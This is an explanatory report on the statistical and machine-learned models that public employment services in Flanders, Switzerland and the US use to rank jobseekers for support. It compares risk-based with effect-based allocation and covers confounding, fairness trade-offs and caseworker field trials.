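# Risks and oversight of machine-learned models that decide which jobseekers get employment support

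## How employment services ration support, and what an effect model predicts

A public employment service is the government body that registers jobseekers, advises them and assigns them to support programmes such as training courses, job-search counselling and subsidised work. Services rarely have a place for every client who could use one, and since the 1990s some have used statistical models to rank clients and decide who gets help first. Most models in use are risk models, which predict how likely a person is to stay unemployed for a long time. Researchers have also proposed effect models, which predict how much a programme would change a given person's outcome. A jobseeker can lose a place because of a wrong or badly chosen prediction of either kind. Errors may affect some groups more than others, or appear only once the labour market has changed. Jobseekers and caseworkers, the employees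 who decide on support, may also be unable to tell why a model produced a particular score.

### Programmes and the shortage of places

*Trends in PES* (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 32 public employment services in the European network, uses the EU's classification of programmes: training, employment incentives, sheltered and supported employment, direct job creation, and start-up incentives. Counselling has a separate heading in the classification, though it competes with these programmes for the same staff and budgets.

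Programmes vary considerably in intensity. *Heterogeneous Employment Effects of Job Search Programmes* (Knaus, Lechner and Strittmatter, 2017) describes the most common Swiss programme, a classroom course of about three weeks in which participants practise writing CVs and staff check the applications they send. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum, 2026) studies a less intensive American scheme. A letter requires new benefit claimants to book a meeting with a job coach within 18 days or risk losing benefits, and a second meeting follows to review their job search.

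Employment services are short of money and staff. *Time to activate labour market policies* (2025), by the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC), puts average spending on programmes at 0.41% of GDP in 2023, with about a quarter of it for training unemployed people. Of the 32 European services, 24 told Jalvingh and colleagues that limited staff was a problem, and 20 had fewer employees in 2025 than in 2023. Greece had 665 clients for each counsellor in May 2024, according to the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*. Governments also keep adding to the groups that services should help, such as workers at risk of losing their jobs and people outside the labour force, according to the OECD's *Reforms of Active Labour Market Policies to Meet Evolving Labour Market Needs* (2026). Rhode Island had room for about 150 new claimants a week, later 135, and filled the places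 by lottery.

### Rules, caseworkers and scores

Employment services rarely allocate support by lottery outside trials. More often, they sort jobseekers by how far they seem to be from finding work. This is called profiling, and services do it using fixed rules, caseworkers' judgement or statistical scores.

A fixed rule admits anyone who meets a criterion such as age or months out of work, often first come, first served. It is cheap and anyone can check it. *Profiling the Unemployed*, a World Bank paper by Loxha and Morgandi (2013), notes that such a rule either pays for people who would have found work anyway or makes people wait for help until they qualify. Greece uses more elaborate rules, sorting jobseekers into five groups with a questionnaire of about 30 items. The most job-ready group gets an automated action plan instead of counselling sessions. In work on the Catalan service's profiling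 rules, Kern notes that hardly anyone tests how well such rules predict.

Caseworkers can consider information that forms don't collect. Swiss federal rules require only that a course be necessary and adequate to improve a person's chances, so the caseworker decides based on the person's employment history and a personal impression of their employability. Jobseekers may apply for a course, but they may also have to attend one or face sanctions. Loxha and Morgandi point out that the quality of such decisions depends on how much time a caseworker has, and they recommend statistical scores for services with little counselling experience and many clients.

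Analysts build a risk model by fitting it to the records of past clients, linking characteristics such as education and work history to later unemployment. They then apply it to new clients to produce a score. The Dutch service began with 550 candidate items and cut them to 20, nearly all of which jobseekers answer online, while the Flemish model uses more than 400 characteristics. Services also differ in what their risk models predict. Those in Australia, Italy and the Netherlands predict the risk of being unemployed for more than twelve months, and those in Belgium and Sweden for more than six. The United States also uses risk models, under a programme Congress created in 1993 that requires states to direct services to claimants with a high predicted probability of using up their benefits.

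Employment services combine the three methods. In Norway, a computer proposes a category for each jobseeker and a counsellor must confirm it. Of the 32 services that Jalvingh and colleagues surveyed, 18 combine digital and in-person profiling, and only Estonia's calls its profiling entirely digital.

Risk models are moderately more accurate than cruder methods. *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* (Van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven, 2021) compared three ways of labelling 33.8% of new Flemish jobseekers as high-risk. The statistical model was 66% accurate, a rule based on low education 58%, and a lottery 50%. For American models that predict which claimants will exhaust their benefits, the paper reports a measure on which a lottery gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 1. If 20% of all claimants exhaust their benefits, and 60% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk do so, the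 measure is 1 − (100 − 60)/(100 − 20) = 0.5. The best state models in the last large comparison reached about 0.25, which in this example would mean that 40% of the top fifth exhaust their benefits.

Mueller and Spinnewijn (2023), in *The Nature of Long-Term Unemployment*, trained a model on Swedish data to predict jobseekers' risk of long unemployment. Adding people's income, employment and benefit histories to basic facts such as age and education more than doubled the model's predictive power. The riskiest fifth of jobseekers had nearly twice the average risk. Mueller and Spinnewijn observe that many countries assign programmes by such risk, but state that they do not estimate the programmes' effects. Even a perfect risk model would not show whether a course would help the person at highest risk.

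### One person, two outcomes

Let Y be 1 if a person has a job a year from now and 0 if not. Write Y(1) for the outcome if the person attends the programme, and Y(0) for the outcome if the same person does not. The effect of the programme on that person is

Y(1) − Y(0).

A jobseeker either attends a support programme or doesn't, so nobody can observe both the outcome with the programme and the outcome without it. A larger database doesn't solve this, because one of the two outcomes is missing for every person in it.

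What data can yield, under certain conditions, is an average over people who resemble one another. If X stands for a person's recorded characteristics, the average gain among people who share them is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X].

Statisticians call this the conditional average treatment effect. An effect model's estimate of it is the predicted effect. A risk model instead estimates the average outcome of past clients with characteristics X, only some of whom attended programmes. If a service has long given effective help to one group, members of that group will look less at risk than they would be if the help stopped.

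Three invented jobseekers and a single free place show how far the rankings can diverge.

| Jobseeker | Chance of a job without the programme | Chance with the programme | Gain | Expected jobs among the three if this person gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 25% | 5 points | 1.55 |
| Ben | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 1.70 |
| Carla | 80% | 82% | 2 points | 1.52 |

Without the programme, an average of 1.50 of the three would find work. Ana, who has the worst prospects, gets the place if they are ranked by risk, Ben if they are ranked by effect, and Carla if they are ranked by success after the programme. A manager whose ministry counts how many participants find work has a reason to prefer Carla, because 82% of people like her find work after the programme, even though 80% would have found it without the programme.

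Even Ben's figure is an average. If the programme raises the number who find work from 50 to 70 among 100 people like him, it may have helped 20 people get a job and cost nobody one. Or it may have helped 50 people get a job and kept 30 from finding one they would otherwise have found. The predicted effect is the same in both cases. Researchers cannot tell the cases apart from records of past clients, because they would need to know what happened to the same person both with and without the programme.

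An effect model's ranking also depends on when Y is measured. People who attend a course have less time to search or may put off taking a job, so they are less likely to find work for a while, which economists call the lock-in effect. Knaus and colleagues estimate that Swiss job-search courses reduced employment for most participants during the first six months. The loss was smaller for people with poor prospects, who had fewer chances to miss, and after six months the effects hardly differed from person to person. An effect model trained on these data with a short horizon would therefore tend to favour people whom a risk model also ranks high. With a two-year horizon, its predictions would differ too little between people to give much basis for ranking them.

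### Confounding

The obvious way to estimate an effect is to compare people who attended with people who did not. In the Swiss records, participants worked 1.21 months on average in the six months after their course began, and non-participants 1.94 months. Lock-in accounts for some of that gap. Some of it may have nothing to do with the course, because caseworkers do not choose participants at random. With D = 1 for participants and D = 0 for everyone else, the raw gap splits into two parts:

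E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]).

The first part is the average effect on the people who attended. The second, in brackets, is the difference that would have existed between the two groups if nobody had attended. Confounding, where some factor influences both who attends and how people fare, usually makes the second part differ from zero. For example, a useful course can look harmful if caseworkers send the clients they worry about most, and a useless course can look good if they send the most motivated.

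A lottery removes the second part, apart from chance differences, if the analyst compares claimants who had the same chance of selection. In Rhode Island, that chance varied by week. With 150 places, a week with 200 new claimants would send 75% of them to the programme, and a week with 400 only 37.5%. In weeks with a large selected share, even claimants who were not selected went on to earn less, and the selected group contained too many people from those weeks. When Li and colleagues pooled all 23,549 claimants, this imbalance hid the programme's effect on earnings and re-employment, even though the lottery was sound. Those selected seemed to earn just $29 a year more than the others, a difference well within chance. When they compared only claimants from the same week, the gain was $1,153 a year, and re-employment rose by about 1.5 percentage points.

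Ordinary administrative records cover people who were not assigned by lottery, so an analyst must assume that, among people with the same X, attendance is unrelated to Y(1) and Y(0). This means that the records must contain every difference that affected both the assignment and the outcome. The assumption is easier to believe when the data are rich. Knaus and colleagues had employment histories, language skills, local labour market conditions and, unusually, the caseworkers' own ratings of how employable their clients were. But a caseworker may notice that someone is depressed or already has an interview lined up, without recording it. No statistical test can confirm that such unrecorded differences did not matter, because the assumption concerns outcomes that nobody observed.

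Timing can also confound the comparison. Someone who finds work in the second month of unemployment cannot join a course in the fourth, so people who find jobs quickly are overrepresented among non-participants. To reduce this bias, Knaus and colleagues drew a fictitious start date for each non-participant and kept only those who were still unemployed on that date. This left 12,998 participants and 72,200 non-participants.

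Estimating a programme's effect also requires comparable people who did and did not attend. If everyone with certain characteristics attends, there are no data on how such people do without the programme. Rhode Island had to select every veteran, so Li and colleagues removed all 42 veterans from the study. According to the OECD, the Irish scheme gives all jobseekers under 25 intensive counselling whatever their risk score. An effect model trained on Irish records could estimate the effect of that counselling on them only by extrapolating from older people. Looser rules make comparison easier. *Actionable Insights from Observational Data* (2026), a study of advanced school classes, relies on open enrolment, which left similar pupils both inside and outside the classes. Caseworkers' discretion can also leave similar jobseekers inside and outside a programme, and a service that replaces it with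 strict allocation by score loses that source of comparison.

### How a causal forest estimates effects

Researchers could estimate effects separately for women, men, people over 50 and other groups, but searching through many groups produces false discoveries. Knaus and colleagues calculate that fifty independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 92% chance of producing at least one. Machine-learning methods make the search more disciplined, and the causal forest is one of the best known.

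A causal forest consists of many decision trees. To grow each tree, the program draws a random part of the data and divides it in two. In the first half, it tries yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is older than 45, and keeps the one that splits people into the two groups for which the estimated effect of support differs most. It then splits each group again in the same way. An ordinary random forest, the kind used in the Flemish risk model, instead uses questions that separate people with different outcomes.

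The program then estimates effects from the second half of the data, which it did not use to choose the questions, so a group that stood out in the first half by luck will usually look ordinary in the second. Suppose one final group contains 40 participants, 20 of whom found work, and 60 non-participants, 24 of whom did. The estimated effect for that group is 50% minus 40%, or 10 percentage points. The program repeats this for many trees, and a person's predicted effect is the average of the estimates for the groups that person falls into.

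Where there was no lottery, the comparison within each group must also adjust for differences between people who attended and people who didn't, and the forest can adjust only for recorded differences. *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026), an economics paper that applies the method to euro adoption, stresses that a causal forest relies on the same assumption of no unrecorded confounding as simpler methods. The forest's flexibility helps to find who gains more, provided the comparison is fair.

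In Rhode Island the comparison was fair because claimants were selected by weekly lottery. Li and colleagues trained a separate forest for each week's lottery, using age, sex, race, education, number of dependants and previous wage, and averaged the predictions. The predicted effect on wages was positive for every claimant and largest for older workers. Their summary that all participants experienced wage benefits goes too far, because some individuals may have earned less as a result even if the average effect among similar people was positive. About 31% of the selected claimants never attended the meeting, so the estimates measure the effect of being selected, including the threat of losing benefits, rather than the effect of coaching alone.

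### From predictions to assignments

An employment service needs an allocation rule to turn predictions into assignments for a limited number of places, and the rule needs a goal. Van Landeghem and colleagues describe a simple rule in Kentucky that is built on a risk model. Each claimant gets a score from 1 to 20, with 5% of claimants at each score. The service invites everyone with a score of 20 to mandatory training, then everyone with a score of 19, and so on until the budget runs out.

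A rule built on an effect model can choose at most K people so as to maximize the sum of w(X) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] over those chosen. K is the number of places, and w(X) is the weight that society gives to a gain for a person with characteristics X. If all weights are equal and K is 1, Ben gets the place, because his gain is 20 points and Ana's is 5. For Ana to get it, a job for someone in her position must count for more than four times as much as a job for someone in his. Some people would accept that weight and others would not, and their disagreement cannot be settled with data. With two places, Ana and Ben are both chosen whether people are ranked by risk or by effect, since Ana is first by risk and second by effect, and Ben is the reverse. How much the choice of model matters therefore depends on how scarce places are.

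Besides setting weights, a state must choose which outcome to improve. In Rhode Island, better-educated and higher-earning claimants had smaller predicted gains in re-employment than others, but their chance of using up their benefits fell by more. A state that wants to raise employment would therefore use the same forests to invite different people than a state that wants fewer claimants to exhaust their benefits. Cut-offs also depend on policy goals. Van Landeghem and colleagues contrast a government that fears leaving people in need without help, and so labels more of them high-risk, with one that fears paying for people who would have managed alone, and labels fewer. Politicians are still making a choice when they leave such settings to analysts. People still disagree about whether places should go to those most at risk or to those who would gain most.

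Many researchers write the allocation rule as a policy tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions chosen to maximise the expected average outcome. They use this form because caseworkers can read it and jobseekers can challenge it. They compare rules by policy value, the expected average outcome if a service assigned everyone by a given rule. For the three jobseekers, the policy value is 51.7% if the place goes to Ana, 56.7% if it goes to Ben and 50.7% if it goes to Carla. For real clients, policy value has to be estimated, because no one can observe the same person's outcome both with and without support.

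### What services use in 2025 and 2026

Counts of employment services that use AI differ widely, mostly because they count different things. In the European survey of spring 2025, 19 of 32 services used AI for some purpose, such as chatbots, document recognition, vacancy matching or profiling. The European Commission's *Trends in PES* (2026), a news article about the same survey, gives 63% for profiling or matching alone. That figure cannot be right if only 19 of 32 services, or about 60%, used AI for any purpose. The survey report's figure is safer to use because the report lists the 19 services by name.

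The clearest count of profiling tools dates from spring 2023, when the OECD surveyed 41 employment services in 39 countries. About 78% had a profiling tool, and about one in six used an AI-powered one. More AI-powered tools are on the way. Finland, for instance, expects to introduce an AI-based assessment of jobseekers' support needs in 2027. Matching people with vacancies is the most common use of AI in these services, according to the OECD's *A new dawn for public employment services*.

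Employment services outside the richer countries may use AI much less. WAPES's *Public Employment Services urged to boost response to labour market shocks* (2026), an announcement from the world association of employment services, reports that only 4% of 78 services use AI-enabled tools such as chatbots. That is about three services, but 17 in Europe alone told Jalvingh and colleagues that they had AI chatbots. The two surveys must therefore have covered different services or counted different things.

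None of these figures separates risk models from effect models. The closest is the OECD's finding that 34% of services had tools for directing people to particular programmes, but many of those were profiling tools that assign each risk group to its own track. Effect models appear mainly in trials and simulations. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) lists studies of Swiss and Belgian records in which rules based on estimated effects would have produced better results than the caseworkers' actual assignments. The studies calculated these results for past clients, whom caseworkers had assigned without those rules. The forests in Rhode Island were also an exploratory analysis after the fact, and the state had chosen its participants by lottery.

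## Flanders: help for those most at risk or those who gain most

VDAB, the public employment service of Flanders, uses a risk model to decide which new jobseekers it should help first. Separate estimates by economists suggest that, in Belgium, the people at highest risk gain little from job-search counselling, while some groups with poor prospects gain a good deal from training.

### How VDAB uses its risk model

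Flanders is the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. VDAB has about 4,500 full-time-equivalent staff there, according to IGAS's *Annex III Belgian Flanders* (2024), a report by French government inspectors who visited in late 2022. VDAB's service is digital by default. Jobseekers who can manage alone may rely on online tools and can phone or email one of three contact centres if they need help. The others have regular appointments in 60 competence centres, which house both counsellors and training.

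When the inspectors visited, employers in Flanders were short of workers. Unemployment was 3.1%, and the vacancy rate was more than twice France's. But about half of VDAB's registered jobseekers had been out of work for over a year at the end of 2021, and unemployment among people born outside the European Union was 9.8%. In a tight labour market, people who can find work unaided soon do, so many of the remaining clients face obstacles that a list of vacancies will not remove.

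VDAB uses its random forest risk model to work out each new registrant's "distance to employment" and gives priority to those most in difficulty. People further from employment also get more intensive support.

In *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) compared jobseekers whom the algorithm selected for counselling, those whom counsellors selected, and those who put themselves forward. The algorithm selected only a small fraction of the sample. Their replication files cover 2020 to 2023, which includes the pandemic, so the proportions may be different in calmer years. An audit of the risk model alone in that period would still have missed most of the decisions about who got counselling.

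Counsellors also appeared to know things about their clients' job prospects that the score did not capture. Suppose the score gives two clients the same 60% risk of long unemployment, but one has a promising interview next week and the other has just begun caring for a sick parent. A counsellor who has spoken to both can choose to call the second. VDAB would lose this information if it let the score decide every case. However, the finding concerns clients' chances of finding work, and a counsellor may be good at predicting who will struggle but not whom counselling would help.

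### Unequal errors in the risk model

Desiere and Struyven (2021), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Classify Jobseekers*, compared the VDAB model's errors by origin among jobseekers who went on to find work. At its most accurate, the model wrongly labelled those of foreign origin high-risk 2.6 times as often as others.

A gap like this can arise even if each label corresponds to the same risk in both groups. In the invented example below, people labelled high-risk have a 70% chance of staying unemployed and people labelled low-risk have a 20% chance, whatever their origin. The groups differ only in how many people get each label.

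| Per 100 jobseekers | Belgian origin | Foreign origin |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 20 | 40 |
| of whom stay unemployed / find work | 14 / 6 | 28 / 12 |
| Labelled low-risk | 80 | 60 |
| of whom stay unemployed / find work | 16 / 64 | 12 / 48 |
| Job-finders wrongly labelled high-risk | 6 of 70 (9%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Long-term unemployed wrongly labelled low-risk | 16 of 30 (53%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |

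The model is right in 154 of these 200 cases, or 77%. A service could equalise the two false-alarm rates by labelling only 17 people of foreign origin high-risk instead of 40. But accuracy would fall to about 72%, and the 23 people who lost the label would include about 16 who do stay unemployed. Alternatively, it could label ten more people of Belgian origin high-risk. Accuracy would fall less, to 74%, but eight of the ten extra places would go to people who would have found work anyway. Desiere and Struyven want policymakers to face this trade-off between accuracy and equity openly, and they designed a chart to help.

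Which group the errors hurt depends on what the label leads to. At VDAB, a high-risk label gives jobseekers priority for help, so a false alarm mainly wastes their time and a counsellor's. It can also put unwelcome pressure on them, since jobseekers on benefits must attend meetings when VDAB summons them. IGAS reports that almost 10% of benefit recipients are sanctioned each year. A person who needs help but gets a low-risk label probably loses more, and in the example that error is more common among people of Belgian origin. A ratio of 2.6 therefore shows that the model treats the groups differently, but not that people of foreign origin get less help as a result.

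### Counselling and the people at greatest risk

Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn have since studied whether the people at greatest risk of long-term unemployment also benefit most from support. They summarised the results in an October 2026 column, which STICERD, a research centre at the London School of Economics, announced in *VOXEU Column by Johannes Spinnewijn and co-authors* (2026). Job-search counselling generally shortened the search for work, but it did little for the people most likely to stay unemployed for a long time. Scarce support could be "substantially more effective" if services considered how much each person is predicted to benefit as well as their risk score, though the notice gives no figure for the improvement.

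It may seem odd that people with the most room for improvement improve so little. One likely reason is that counselling of this kind helps people to search, and some jobseekers' main obstacle is something else, such as poor health or weak Dutch. There is also a simple mathematical relation between risk and gain. Let L(0) be 1 if a person would become long-term unemployed without counselling, and 0 if not, and let L(1) be the same with counselling. Counselling can prevent long-term unemployment only in someone who would otherwise have experienced it, so for people with characteristics X,

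E[L(0) − L(1) | X] ≤ P(L(0) = 1 | X).

The left side is the average gain and the right side is the risk without counselling, so the average gain on this outcome cannot exceed the risk. A jobseeker with a 10% risk can gain at most 10 percentage points. One with an 80% risk could gain up to 80 points, but may gain nothing.

Using both predictions can therefore make sense. Suppose a service has 100 counselling places and three groups of 100 jobseekers (again, the numbers are invented).

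| Group | Long-term unemployed without counselling | With counselling | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 79 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| C | 25 | 15 | 10 |

If the service ranks people by risk, group A gets the places and counselling prevents one case of long-term unemployment. If it ranks them by gain, group C gets the places and counselling prevents ten cases. A third option is to consider only people with a risk above 50% and rank them by gain. Group B then gets the places, and counselling prevents nine cases among people with much worse prospects than group C. Somebody still has to choose the 50% cut-off, and group A still gets no places.

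An error in either prediction can remove the advantage, and predicted effects are usually much less certain than predicted risks. If the service wrongly predicted a gain of 10 for group A and 1 for group B, the third rule would give the places to group A.

### Three training programmes

The findings for training are different. *Priority to unemployed immigrants?* (Cockx, Lechner and Bollens, 2023) estimated the effects of three VDAB programmes and simulated new ways to allocate places. Lechner has also worked on the Swiss data, and Bollens worked at VDAB, which supplied the records. The paper changed considerably between drafts. The details below on data, average effects and groups come from the May 2020 draft (Cockx, Lechner and Bollens, 2020), and the simulation results come from the final 2023 article.

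The study covers people aged 21 to 55 who lost a job and claimed benefits between December 2014 and June 2016. At the time, VDAB's computer system indicated whether caseworkers should invite a jobseeker to another meeting, and the caseworker then judged which services the person needed. The analysts compared 3,640 people who began one of the three programmes within nine months of becoming unemployed with 56,324 who began no programme in that time.

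| Programme | Participants | Average length | Estimated effect on time in work over 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short vocational training | 1,305 | 3.8 months | +3.4 months |
| Longer vocational training | 1,220 | 7.2 months | +1 month |
| Orientation training | 1,115 | 1.1 months | −1.4 months |

Vocational training teaches the skills for a particular occupation, and orientation training helps people decide which occupation to aim for. All three programmes had positive effects once the lock-in period was over. The published article still reports this finding. But the lock-in effect of orientation training was so large and lasted so long that, over two and a half years, participants worked less in total than they would have without it. That is surprising for a course of about a month. Perhaps many participants went on to other training, or perhaps people who do not know what work they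 want differ from other jobseekers in ways that are not recorded in the data.

Caseworkers did not assign places by lottery, so these estimates, like the Swiss ones, assume no unrecorded confounding. This is easier to believe because VDAB's records include employment and unemployment histories going back to 1991. Cockx and colleagues also ran placebo tests, which look for an "effect" where there cannot be one, for instance on employment before the programme began. Such an effect would mean that trainees already differed from non-trainees and the comparison was unfair, but the three programmes passed the tests.

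Intensive counselling did not pass, so the analysts left it out. This fits the finding by Ernst and colleagues that counsellors know things about their clients that are not in the data. If counsellors use this knowledge to decide who gets counselling, their choices confound the comparison. A model of the effect of counselling therefore needs either better records or some randomness in who gets a place.

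The analysts estimated individual effects with a modified causal forest, which can handle several programmes at once and accounts for selection bias when splitting people into groups. Recent migrants with poor Dutch gained the most. Swiss job-search courses also helped foreigners more, but only during the lock-in period, whereas in Flanders the advantage persisted after the training had ended. Migrants with poor Dutch are also less likely than most to find work on their own, so some of the people who most need help are also among those who gain most from these programmes.

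The jobseekers most at risk are not always those who gain most, though. In the first draft of their paper, Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2019) tested a simple rule that gave priority to people with low employability, mostly recent migrants. It achieved about half the gain of more sophisticated rules. This figure may not hold in the later revisions, but it is the closest this work comes to directly comparing ranking by need with ranking by gain. It suggests that ranking by need alone would capture a fair part of the benefit.

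### Reassigning the places

The published simulations changed who got places in each programme while keeping the number of places within its limits. The goal was to increase time in employment and reduce time in unemployment, weighted equally. A "black-box" rule, which assigns people directly from the programmes' predicted effects on them, would have added more than one month of employment and cut more than one month of unemployment, on average, within 30 months of the programme's start. A shallow policy tree would have achieved about 85% of this.

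A gain of one month in 30 is modest for each person, but it requires no extra places. The tree also loses little by being readable. That second result is less settled, because the abstract of the 2020 draft put the tree's share at about 70%. The difference between the two versions shows how much such figures depend on analysts' choices.

The 2020 draft describes a tree with three levels of questions. Most of its employment gains came from moving two groups to different programmes. People over 28 born in an eastern EU country would go to longer vocational training if they had worked in Belgium for more than nine months, and to shorter vocational training if not. People from other foreign countries who spoke poor Dutch would go to orientation training, even though that programme reduced employment on average. Some formal fairness standards forbid using country of birth to help decide such outcomes.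 A jobseeker who read this rule would see that it does so, but a black-box rule could use the same information without anybody noticing.

The tree could include only programmes that the analysts were able to evaluate. They dropped Dutch language courses because nearly all the participants were foreigners with limited language skills, and too few similar people outside the courses were available for comparison. The rule therefore sends people with poor Dutch to a course about choosing an occupation, although a Dutch course was never among the options. The recommendation may still be good, but it may not be the best that VDAB could offer them.

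The migrants in the data were also an unusual group. Until October 2016, people could qualify for Belgian unemployment benefits based on jobs they had held abroad, if they had worked at least one day in Belgium. Many recent arrivals in the study may therefore have had solid work histories elsewhere and lacked only the local language and contacts. Training could help later migrants less if they have weaker work histories.

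### Why the best-looking option tends to disappoint

Even if the comparison behind an effect model is fair, a rule that picks the programme with the best predicted result for each person will usually look better than it is. Suppose three programmes would each give a jobseeker exactly 2 extra months of work. The analyst has only an estimate for each programme, which is equally likely to be 1 month too high or 1 month too low, so each estimate is either 3 months or 1 month.

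The rule picks the programme with the highest estimate. There are eight equally likely combinations of errors, and in seven of them at least one programme has an estimate of 3. Only if all three errors are negative is the highest estimate 1. The average of the highest estimate is

(7/8) × 3 + (1/8) × 1 = 2.75 months.

The jobseeker will gain 2 months whichever programme the rule picks. The other 0.75 months of the predicted gain are not real. Each estimate is right on average, but choosing the highest one favours programmes whose effects were overestimated by chance. The error in the predicted gain grows with the number of options and the size of the errors in the estimates. If each estimate could be 2 months off instead of 1, the predicted gain would be 3.5 months. Predicted gains are also too high when a service has one programme and gives the places to the people with the highest predicted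 effects.

A causal forest splits its data to make each individual estimate less biased, but this does not solve the problem, which arises later, when a rule compares the estimates and keeps the largest.

The analyst can fix this by evaluating the finished rule on held-out data, which are records of people whose data were not used to build it. In the example, a fresh estimate for the chosen programme is again equally likely to be 3 or 1, whatever the first estimate was, so it averages 2, the true gain.

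With real records, the analyst cannot send people in the held-out data to the programme that the rule recommends, but some will have attended it anyway. Say the held-out data contain 1,000 people, and the rule would send 200 on a short course. Of those 200, 20 attended the course and worked for 16 months on average, while the other 180 attended no programme and worked for 13. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the course adds 3 months of work for people whom the rule selects, or 0.6 months per person across all 1,000. If the model had predicted a gain of 4.5 months for the 200, about a third of that was probably noise. In practice, analysts also reweight the data to allow for recorded differences between those who attended and those who did not.

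Twenty people are too few for a reliable answer, and this is the method's main drawback. Flanders had 1,305 participants in short vocational training, so setting half of them aside leaves about 650 from which to learn who benefits. A common compromise is to divide the data into, for example, five parts, build the rule on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test once. Analysts must also avoid trying dozens of rules on the same held-out data and reporting the best one, because that brings back the original problem. Holding out data also does not correct for confounding, because if caseworkers sent their most motivated clients on the course, both halves of the records contain the same bias.

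Cockx and colleagues raise the concern that black-box assignment may overfit, meaning that a flexible rule may fit the noise in its data. A shallow tree is less prone to this because it must treat large groups of people alike. If noise inflates the black-box rule's estimated gain more than the tree's, the tree's true share of the black-box gain is higher than 85%.

### Need against gain

Supporters of priority by need argue that a job is worth more to someone who would otherwise spend years without one. They can also argue that people who would soon find work anyway have a weaker claim on a public service. Risk scores are also easier to check than predictions of how much support will help. A service can wait six months and count how many of its high-risk clients are still unemployed, although any help it gives them in the meantime will distort the count.

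Supporters of priority by gain reply that a place on a programme is only valuable if it changes something. Giving it to someone it does not help leaves another person without a job. A ministry's extra weight on gains for the worst-off does not justify priority by need when those gains are zero, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero. The 2026 finding on counselling is therefore a problem for VDAB's approach. If counselling does next to nothing for those at greatest risk, even a government that cares most about them has little reason to offer it to them first. It could still have other reasons to see them, such as checking on their health or finding out what else they need.

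But a small predicted gain depends on the programme as well as the person. If a service designs its counselling for people with good Dutch and recent work experience, those people will gain most, the effect model will rank them first, and the service will have even less reason to develop anything for the others. Ranking by gain would then give the service a reason not to help people because its counselling wasn't designed for them. Austria's plan to favour jobseekers with middling prospects met a similar objection.

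According to STICERD, Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn argue that people who are hardest to help need a different kind of support. The training results support this view, since recent migrants with poor Dutch gained more than others from training, and the gain lasted. *Which training leads to employment*, a comparison of training types in Flanders, also found large differences between programmes. Training for a particular occupation helped people into regular jobs, as did unpaid-contract placements that let them gain experience and contacts at a workplace, while general classroom courses had no effect. Subsidised jobs had moderate, short-lived benefits once the analysis accounted for employers' tendency to recruit stronger candidates. That tendency is a further obstacle for people at high risk, because an employment service cannot make employers choose the people it sends them.

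The answer works only if the different help exists and somebody checks that it works, and neither is certain for some jobseekers. Benefits had no time limit when the jobseekers studied by Cockx and colleagues were unemployed. Belgium has since introduced a two-year limit, and Belga News Agency's *Nearly 44,000 Flemish job seekers risk losing benefits* (2026) reports that almost 44,000 Flemish jobseekers were at risk of losing benefits in the first half of 2026. The Brussels Times' *Flemish unemployment benefit claimants fall by more than 25,000 in a year* (2026) reports that only 89,183 of nearly 215,000 unemployed jobseekers were receiving or applying for benefits by the end of October.

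In response, VDAB is preparing a personal offer of a job or training for everyone who is about to lose benefits, according to The Brussels Times' *Flemish people set to lose benefits will receive job or training offer*. This is a fixed rule based on a deadline, and it uses neither kind of model. It reaches people who have been unemployed for a long time, whatever their score, but does not identify which offer would help whom. The old estimates are an uncertain guide here, because people whose benefits are about to end may search harder without training and so lose more search time by attending a course.

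Some people who lose unemployment benefits can turn to social assistance, which local welfare centres run. The Flemish government does not measure whether work programmes at these centres lead to lasting employment, as the employment minister, Zuhal Demir, told a member of parliament. The Brussels Times' *No insight into effectiveness of Flemish employment programs* (2026) reports that Demir could not say how many participants in one such programme had a job six or twelve months later. Without those figures, nobody can build an effect model for these people or find out whether the different kind of help works for them.

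## Switzerland: field trials of predictions given to caseworkers

The Flemish simulations assumed that caseworkers would follow the rule. Two Swiss field trials tested how caseworkers respond to predictions they are free to ignore. In 2005, caseworkers received recommendations from an effect model but did not change what they did. In 2013, caseworkers in the canton of Fribourg received forecasts from a risk model and gave extra attention to the people with the best forecasts, although the aim had been to help those with the worst.

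### An effect model in 21 offices

Earlier studies of Swiss records had suggested that caseworkers chose programmes no better than a lottery would. The Swiss economics ministry therefore paid for a trial of a system that recommended a programme for each client. The trial ran from mid-2005 to December 2005 in 21 offices in Basel, Bern, St. Gallen, Zürich and Geneva. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports the results.

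The researchers fitted their model to the records of 460,442 people who registered as jobseekers between 2001 and 2003. For each current client, it predicted the number of months in stable work over the next year under each of six to eight options, including no programme for now. Only jobs lasting at least three months counted as stable. The table shows one client's predictions. The last column, added here, gives the predicted effect of each programme.

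| Option | Predicted months in stable work | Difference from no programme |
|---|---|---|
| No programme for now | 6.7 | – |
| Computer course | 6.1 | −0.6 |
| Further training | 5.7 | −1.0 |
| Language course | 4.1 | −2.6 |
| Employment programme | 3.0 | −3.7 |
| Job-search or personality course | 2.7 | −4.0 |

The screen marked the best options in green and the worst in red. If several options were statistically indistinguishable, all of them were green, as "no programme" and the computer course were for this client. The researchers advised caseworkers to pick a green option, preferably the one with the highest figure.

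In each office, the researchers randomly chose half of the regular caseworkers to have access to the predictions. In total, 146 had access and 137 did not. The researchers randomized caseworkers rather than clients because a caseworker who saw predictions for some clients might apply the same advice to others. Before randomizing, they excluded caseworkers who had said they were unwilling to take part, so the remaining caseworkers were probably more open to the system than average.

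The model made predictions for 18,713 clients of caseworkers who had access to the predictions, and for 16,677 clients of caseworkers who never saw them. The researchers could therefore count how often caseworkers chose the recommended option without seeing the recommendation.

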